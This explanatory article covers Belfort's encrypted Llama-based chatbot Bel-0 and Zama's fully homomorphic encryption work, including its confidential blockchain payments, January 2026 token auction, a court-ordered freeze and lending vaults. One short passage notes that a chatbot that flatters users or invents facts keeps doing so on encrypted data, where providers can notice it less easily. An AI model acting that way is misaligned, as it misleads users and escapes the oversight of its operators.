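On 30 November 2026, Belfort, a Belgian company that grew out of KU Leuven's cryptography group COSIC, released an encrypted chatbot called Bel-0. In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, Belfort's chief executive, De Poorter (2026), called it the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. Bel-0 uses Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and runs on eight Nvidia B200 processors. It starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second, which De Poorter put at more than 20 times the speed of the best academic prototypes.

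Belfort's *Current limitations*, part of its white paper, gives the speed more exactly as 1.7 tokens per second, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute. "Dozens" means at least 24, so Bel-0 would have to be about 14 times faster to reach the bottom of Hindi's range. Bel-0 also isn't Zama's work. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it uses CKKS, a different scheme from TFHE. CKKS does approximate calculations on many numbers at once, which suits the long lists of numbers in a language model.

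The cost is a bigger problem than the speed. 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that Bel-0 is 70 times slower than a comparable unencrypted service and costs about 600 times as much. It costs more partly because it serves one user at a time, whereas ordinary chatbots spread the cost of their processors over many users. Belfort estimates that if several users shared one processor, it could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar, which would still be around $360 per million tokens.

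Bel-0 also limits prompts to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the prompt and answer together to 513 tokens. This is because the model keeps encrypted intermediate results that grow with the text, and all of them have to stay in the processors' memory. For the same reason, each prompt starts a new conversation, so users can't ask follow-up questions.

The public demo doesn't yet deliver the privacy that the announcement describes. De Poorter wrote that only the user holds the key, but according to Belfort's white paper, all users of the preview share one secret key. The paper also publishes the seed from which anyone can generate that key, so anyone who intercepts an encrypted prompt can read it. 4Nieuws reported that WIRED also found that the key was on Belfort's own server, so the company could in principle decrypt the conversations. Belfort does tell people to enter only test data.

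The shared key is a shortcut that avoids large uploads and storage, though testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys. For each secret key, the server needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys, the encrypted material that lets it calculate and bootstrap. For a thousand users with separate keys, it would need about 45 terabytes, and each user would have to upload 45 GB once. Conversations use far less data, with about 1.4 MB of traffic for an answer of 100 tokens.

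Bel-0 shows that an encrypted language model can work from prompt to answer, which was in doubt when Hindi set his target. Belfort plans later versions with 27 and 70 billion parameters. By 2029, it wants special hardware to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house.

### Hindi's views on AI and privacy, and the alternatives

Hindi has said for years that people shouldn't have to think about privacy. In 2022 he described to Console a future web standard called "HTTPZ", with the Z standing for "zero trust", in which the browser would manage the encryption keys and the server would never see readable data. He held a similar view in December 2025, when he told Bankless that encryption would end up in everything people do online, including AI.

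Hindi also thinks that AI companies would offer their services without seeing users' data if they could. "Data is toxic for a company," he told Bankless, because it brings liability. When the interviewer objected that companies want data to sell advertising, Hindi replied that advertising could be confidential too. Leaks and lawsuits do make data a burden, but it is also valuable, as the report that Hindi co-led in 2017 had stressed.

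Hindi's explanations for the lack of encrypted AI aren't fully consistent. He told Bankless that everybody wants confidentiality but that providing it is "economically" infeasible, because AI companies are short of computing power and can't spare any for encryption. A month later he told Around The Coin that there was no demand, because people already trust companies like Google with their data. Perhaps customers would like encrypted AI but won't pay much extra for it. Bel-0 supports the economic explanation, since few customers would pay 600 times the price.

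They also have cheaper ways to keep their data private. One is secure hardware, a protected area of a chip that the server's owner isn't supposed to be able to look into. As Miller (2026) explained in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, the prompt travels encrypted to the protected area, and only the code running there can read it. The hardware signs a certificate identifying that code, which the user's software can check before it sends anything. Because the model works on readable data inside the chip, it avoids the huge amount of computation that encrypted data requires. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a system, and Anthropic has published a white paper on one. In a post on Y Combinator's site, a startup that sells this kind of product said FHE was impractical for language models "for the foreseeable future".

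Hindi objects to secure hardware because, as he said on Around The Coin, it has been "completely broken". Users have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The companies that run the service can also fail. Miller described a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs only on secure hardware. This alone doesn't show that anyone broke the hardware. Hindi told Bankless that Zama also uses secure hardware as an extra layer of protection, requiring the firms that share its decryption key to run their software inside it.

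The other alternative is to run the AI on the user's own device, as Hindi did at Snips. Apple does this for small tasks and sends only larger ones to its servers, according to Semafor's *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy wary users*. Meta lets anyone download Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind Bel-0. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up about 4 GB, so a good laptop can run it faster than Bel-0 does. Encryption is worth the slowdown only for models that are too large for the user's machine or that their owners won't release, and nobody has yet shown such a model running encrypted at a useful speed.

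Even fast and cheap encryption would leave some information exposed. Belfort points out that the server still sees when a request arrives, how large it is and which network address it came from. The user also gets no proof that the server ran the right model, since it could substitute a worse one and still return a valid encrypted answer. Ordinary AI services don't offer such proof either.

Encryption also doesn't change how a model behaves. A chatbot that flatters its users or invents facts will do the same on encrypted data, and the provider will have more trouble noticing because it can't read the conversations. It will also have more trouble noticing users who ask for help with a crime. The provider could run an encrypted filter over their prompts, but only the user would be able to read the result. An assistant that acts for its user must also reveal some data, such as the user's name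 when it books a flight. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, the cryptographer Green (2025) expected AI systems to read people's most intimate conversations and compactly summarize their lives. FHE could hide such a summary from the company that runs the server, but it wouldn't limit what the assistant does with the summary.

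## Zama's move to blockchains and its 2026 token auction

While encrypted AI was still too slow to sell, Zama found a use for FHE in blockchain payments, which need far less computation. A payment is mostly one comparison, one subtraction and one addition.

### Public records and banks

If a company pays its staff on a public blockchain in a stablecoin (a token meant to stay worth one dollar), competitors who know the company's address can see every salary. Bots can spot a trader's large order before it goes through, buy first and push up the price. Hindi said in Zama's 2026 announcement, *The First DeFi Yield Venue for Confidential USDC (cUSDC)*, that using a public blockchain had meant "exposing your entire financial playbook to your competitors". Zama argued in its litepaper, a summary of the system, that this lack of confidentiality had pushed banks onto private blockchains that don't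 work well together.

The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for demand comes from Zama and its partners. Zama says JP Morgan built a proof of concept with its technology, which shows interest but no commitment to use it. Banks also worry about money laundering. Zama wrote in June 2026 that prospective partners wouldn't use its system without strong controls against it.

In June 2025, Hindi predicted that "ultimately most blockchain transactions will need to be confidential" (Tech.eu, *Zama becomes 1st fully homomorphic encryption unicorn with $57M raise*). He gave no deadline, so the forecast is hard to test. In January 2026, Zama (2026) went further and prematurely declared that "the days of fully transparent transactions are behind us".

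### How a confidential payment works

The Zama Protocol went live around the end of 2025 on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for running programs called smart contracts. Suppose a company has $100 in USDC, a stablecoin from the American firm Circle, and wants to pay a supplier $30 without revealing the amount. It first deposits the USDC in a Zama contract and receives the same amount of confidential USDC (cUSDC), a step Zama calls shielding. Everyone can see the deposit, but the amounts of later payments are encrypted.

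The company's app encrypts the number 30 with a public key that all users share. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the app encrypted the number correctly without revealing it. Ethereum can't run FHE itself, so the cUSDC contract only records placeholders for the new balances and signals which calculations it needs. Outside servers called coprocessors check the proof and calculate on the encrypted numbers. If $b$ is the company's balance and $a$ is the payment, the amount that moves is

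$$t = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \le b \\ 0 & \text{if } a > b \end{cases}$$

The coprocessors subtract $t$, which is 30 here, from the company's balance and add it to the supplier's. If the company had only $20, an ordinary contract would reject the payment. Nobody running this contract can see that the balance is too small, so the payment goes through with an encrypted amount of zero.

Zama gives the number of coprocessors as three in one part of its litepaper and five in another, and names five operators, including itself. The coprocessors compare their results and accept the one most of them reached. Anyone else can repeat the calculation to check it.

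Decrypting the supplier's new balance requires a secret key that no single organisation has. Thirteen key holders each have a share of it, among them the wallet maker Ledger, the custody firm Fireblocks and again Zama. The cUSDC contract keeps a list of who may read each number. If the supplier is on the list for its balance, the key holders use their shares to decrypt it together. Zama says this takes a two-thirds majority, or nine of the 13, and that the answer is still correct if up to a third of them misbehave. Zama's fees for a typical payment are between $0.008 and $0.80, depending on volume discounts.

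### What users still have to trust

Because all users share one public key, anyone with the matching secret key could read everyone's balances. They could probably read old payments too, since outsiders need access to the encrypted data to check the calculations. Users therefore have to trust that the key holders won't secretly pool their shares of the secret key. Legitimate decryption requests are public, but holders who did so wouldn't need to make a request.

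Zama replies that the key holders are well-known companies with a lot of business to lose, and that most comparable projects use only three to five. The key holders must use secure hardware that runs on Amazon's servers. Zama says that extracting the key would require help from Amazon and "multiple" key holders, but it doesn't say how many. The hardware adds protection but also makes all 13 key holders depend on Amazon. Zama wants to expand the group to about a hundred and eventually have each member prove that it did its part correctly.

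Users must also trust the people who write the contracts. A token's issuer can give itself permission to read every balance, so "confidential" balances may still be visible to the issuer. Any single operator can also pause the whole protocol in an emergency.

### Speed and rival methods

Zama says it has raised the protocol's capacity from 0.2 transactions per second to over 20, enough for all of Ethereum. It planned to reach 500 to 1,000 per second on each blockchain by the end of 2026 by switching to graphics processors. It also planned to exceed 100,000 with specialized chips, the first of which it expects in 2027 or 2028. Tech.eu reported in June 2025 that Zama could already handle hundreds per second with graphics processors. This was presumably in tests, since the later litepaper still describes the switch as a plan.

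Adding servers helps with independent payments, but it helps less when many calculations change the same balance, because each has to wait for the one before. Checking that calculations were done correctly is also difficult. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security company that is also one of the 13 key holders, warned that FHE is already slow and that proving each calculation with a zero-knowledge proof would be extremely slow. Zama agrees that this is impractical for now. It uses such proofs only for the numbers users send in, and relies on agreement among a majority of the coprocessors for the rest.

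Some rivals use zero-knowledge proofs for the whole transaction. This works well when one person knows all the data, but it is harder when a contract has to combine secrets from several people, because whoever makes the proof normally needs to see them. FHE avoids this problem. Zama's own comparison chart gives its system full marks and every rival at least one failure, but Zama has an interest in that result. IPTF's *Zama*, a page from an Ethereum privacy task force, lists Zama as a good fit for encrypted balances and amounts, but not as a substitute for blockchains that get their privacy from zero-knowledge proofs.

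Zama has competitors in FHE. *Fhenix* (Pickering, 2026) describes a company whose coprocessor also lets contracts on existing blockchains calculate on encrypted data. Zama says that nearly all decentralised FHE projects use its technology and claims 70% of the market among developers, but gives no independent source for either claim.

### Funding from 2020 to 2025

Zama's early funding rounds were small. DefiLlama (2026), a site that tracks blockchain finance, lists rounds of $1.1 million in April 2020 and $7.8 million in June 2021. The first large round came in March 2024, when investors including Multicoin Capital and Protocol Labs put in $73 million. In June 2025 Blockchange Ventures and Pantera Capital led a $57 million round that valued Zama at more than $1 billion, or $1.2 billion according to Zama's litepaper.

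These four rounds add up to $138.9 million, but Zama says it had raised over $150 million. The difference may come from smaller investments that DefiLlama doesn't list. Hindi said the 2025 round was meant more to bring in useful blockchain investors than to raise cash, before the network and its token launched.

### The auction of January 2026

Zama created 11 billion ZAMA tokens and offered 12% of them to the public. Holders of a digital collectible that Zama had given to early supporters could buy 2% at the minimum price of $0.005. Zama offered another 8% in the main auction, from 21 to 24 January, and the last 2% afterwards at the clearing price.

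Zama explained the rules in a post signed by Hindi. Each bid had a public price and an encrypted number of tokens. When bidding closed, the contract filled the bids from the highest price down until it ran out of tokens. The price of the lowest successful bid became the clearing price, and everyone who had bid more got a refund of the difference.

In Zama's example, 1,000 tokens are for sale. Alice bids for 400 at $5, Bob for 600 at $4 and Charlie for 300 at $3. Alice and Bob take all the tokens, so the clearing price is $4. Alice gets back $400 and Charlie gets back all his money. If Bob had bid for 800, he would have received the remaining 600 and a refund of $800.

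Hindi argued that secret bidding gives a better price, because people who see each other's bids react to them instead of deciding what the token is worth. Zama's auction was only partly secret. Bidders could see the price of each bid, but not whether a bid of $0.10 was for one token or a million. They could also see how much each address had shielded, so Zama advised people to shield more than they planned to bid.

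The clearing price was $0.05, ten times the minimum. Reports of the result mix up several amounts:

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $121 million | Money that people encrypted during the auction |
| $118.5 million | Money committed to bids, including money that went back to bidders |
| $44 million | The price of the 880 million tokens in the main auction |
| $550 million | All 11 billion tokens at the clearing price |

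The Defiant's *Zama’s Encrypted Ethereum Token Auction Draws $118M in Commitments* counted 11,103 bidders. Some later reports wrongly said Zama had "raised" $118.5 million. The $121 million in The Block's *Zama launches token, debuts privacy metric after more than $121 million shielded* (2026) is the amount shielded, not the amount raised. The figures in Hindi's post on the auction rules support a total of $44 million for the main auction, which offered 8% of 11 billion tokens, or 880 million, at $0.05 each. DefiLlama records the same sum. If Zama also sold all the tokens in the two smaller sales, they brought in another $1.1 million and $11 million, for a total of about $56 million.

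Zama also said demand exceeded supply by 218%. The dollar figures don't match that, because $118.5 million is only 169% more than $44 million. Zama may have counted all the tokens people bid for, including those in bids too low to succeed.

Hindi said before the sale that it was "technically not a raise" but a way to get tokens to users and operators, according to The Block's *Zama launching token sale at $55 million floor FDV via CoinList* (2026). But it brought in at least $44 million, and Zama later called it an ICO. Still, Zama's token was usable immediately, whereas Snips had planned to sell tokens to fund a speaker it hadn't built.

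The $550 million token valuation and the $1.2 billion valuation from June 2025 measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Zama had lost half its value. The $1.2 billion was a price for the company's shares, which give their owners a stake in everything it owns, including its software licensing business. A ZAMA token lets its holder pay fees and earn rewards for helping to run the network. The two values also overlap, because venture investors and angels were due to receive 30% of the tokens, and another 20% went to the treasury. The $550 million is the auction price multiplied by all 11 billion tokens, but 80% of them weren't yet in circulation, and nobody knows what price buyers would have paid for all of them.

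### The token price after the auction

Trading began on 2 February 2026, and most auction buyers were soon losing money. The Defiant's *Zama Token Debuts at $400 Milion Valuation* reported a price of $0.035, 30% below what they had paid. On 12 February the price fell to $0.0167, the lowest recorded in CoinMarketCap's *Zama price* (2026). As of mid-May, the token had never traded above $0.042, according to CryptoSlate's *Zama* (2026).

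This casts doubt on Zama's claim that auctions find an accurate price. The highest bidders in an auction tend to overestimate the value of what they are buying. Early supporters could also sell at $0.035 for seven times what they paid, which probably pushed the price down.

The price recovered over the summer and reached a record $0.105 on 21 September. According to Coinbase's *About Zama*, it had fallen back to $0.0457 by 5 December, about 9% below the clearing price. Other tokens on Ethereum had also fallen sharply that month.

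### The frozen contract and illicit finance

On 11 May 2026 someone shielded about $12.5 million in USDC through Zama's cUSDC contract. Later that month, investors in Overnight Finance, an unrelated project, sued its creator, alleging that the money came from a shared treasury. The creator disputed this and said the transfer was meant to hide the balance for personal safety. On 29 May a US federal judge ordered Circle to block the money. The Block's *Court-ordered Circle freeze traps $12.6 million in Zama cUSDC contract* (2026) reported that Circle froze the entire contract, which held $12.6 million, because all cUSDC users' deposits are kept there together.

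The court lifted the freeze on 1 June. The Defiant's *US Court Lifts Circle Freeze on Zama's $12.5M cUSDC Contract* noted that the lawsuit continues and that Circle can still freeze a shared contract if a court orders it to. Encryption therefore hides a user's balance but doesn't stop the issuer of the underlying stablecoin from freezing it.

Hindi said Zama was "really useless" for hackers who want to hide their trail, because it conceals amounts but not senders or recipients. Zama (2026) compared itself to the encryption on ordinary websites, which hides what people send but not whom they contact. This makes it different from mixers, which pool many people's money to obscure where it came from. But hidden amounts can still help a criminal, who could make payments to a hundred addresses and put nearly all the money in one, so that an investigator would have to follow all hundred.

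Zama promised that if Circle froze someone's address, the cUSDC at that address would freeze too, which should reduce the need to block everyone. It also planned a council to handle legal requests. In July it announced that Elliptic, a firm that traces blockchain payments, would check the risk of wallets that use Zama's lending products. The company's press release, *Zama and Elliptic Partner to Define Compliant Confidential Finance* (Brave New Coin, 2026), doesn't report any results.

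### Confidential lending and actual use

The freeze also showed how few people were using cUSDC. Hindi admitted that one depositor accounted for more than 99% of the cUSDC, because "there wasn't much utility yet". Zama's main confidential stablecoin, based on USDT, appeared to get more use. People had shielded over $129 million in total by June, but about $121 million of that was during the auction, so the following four months added little.

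Zama responded by letting people earn interest. On 23 June it opened a vault with Morpho, a lending service on Ethereum, and Steakhouse Financial, which manages the loans. A vault pools deposits and lends them to borrowers who put up other tokens as security. According to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), which condenses Zama's own posts, the new vault collects encrypted deposits for 24 hours and then reveals only their total. The money goes into Steakhouse's existing public vault, so the lending isn't encrypted. Privacy depends on how many people deposit in the same batch. If only one person does, the total reveals the amount they deposited.

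To encourage people to join, Zama offered a $25,000 prize draw and 12 weeks of extra interest, and promised to shield $5 million of its own. In September it announced 16 more vaults and said the first had reached $40 million in seven weeks, according to another press release, Brave New Coin's *Zama Opens Confidential Access to DeFi's Existing Yield Venues* (2026). Independent figures make the $40 million believable. DefiLlama recorded $18 million in the whole protocol on 19 June, and CoinMarketCap recorded $61 million on 7 August.

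Deposits peaked at $137 million on 26 October and fell to $75 million by 23 November. Some of the new vaults hold a token that tracks bitcoin, so falling prices may explain part of the drop, but users probably withdrew money too. At $75 million, Zama was the third-largest privacy protocol that DefiLlama tracked. By comparison, Morpho had over $11 billion in deposits in June.

Zama had planned to expand to other Ethereum-compatible blockchains in the first half of 2026 and to Solana, a faster rival, in the second. In late November, DefiLlama still showed all of its deposits on Ethereum. Fee income also appears to be small. Zama destroys every token it receives in fees and creates new ones to reward operators, initially at 5% a year. By December the supply had grown from 11 billion to about 11.4 billion, so Zama had destroyed far fewer tokens than it had created.
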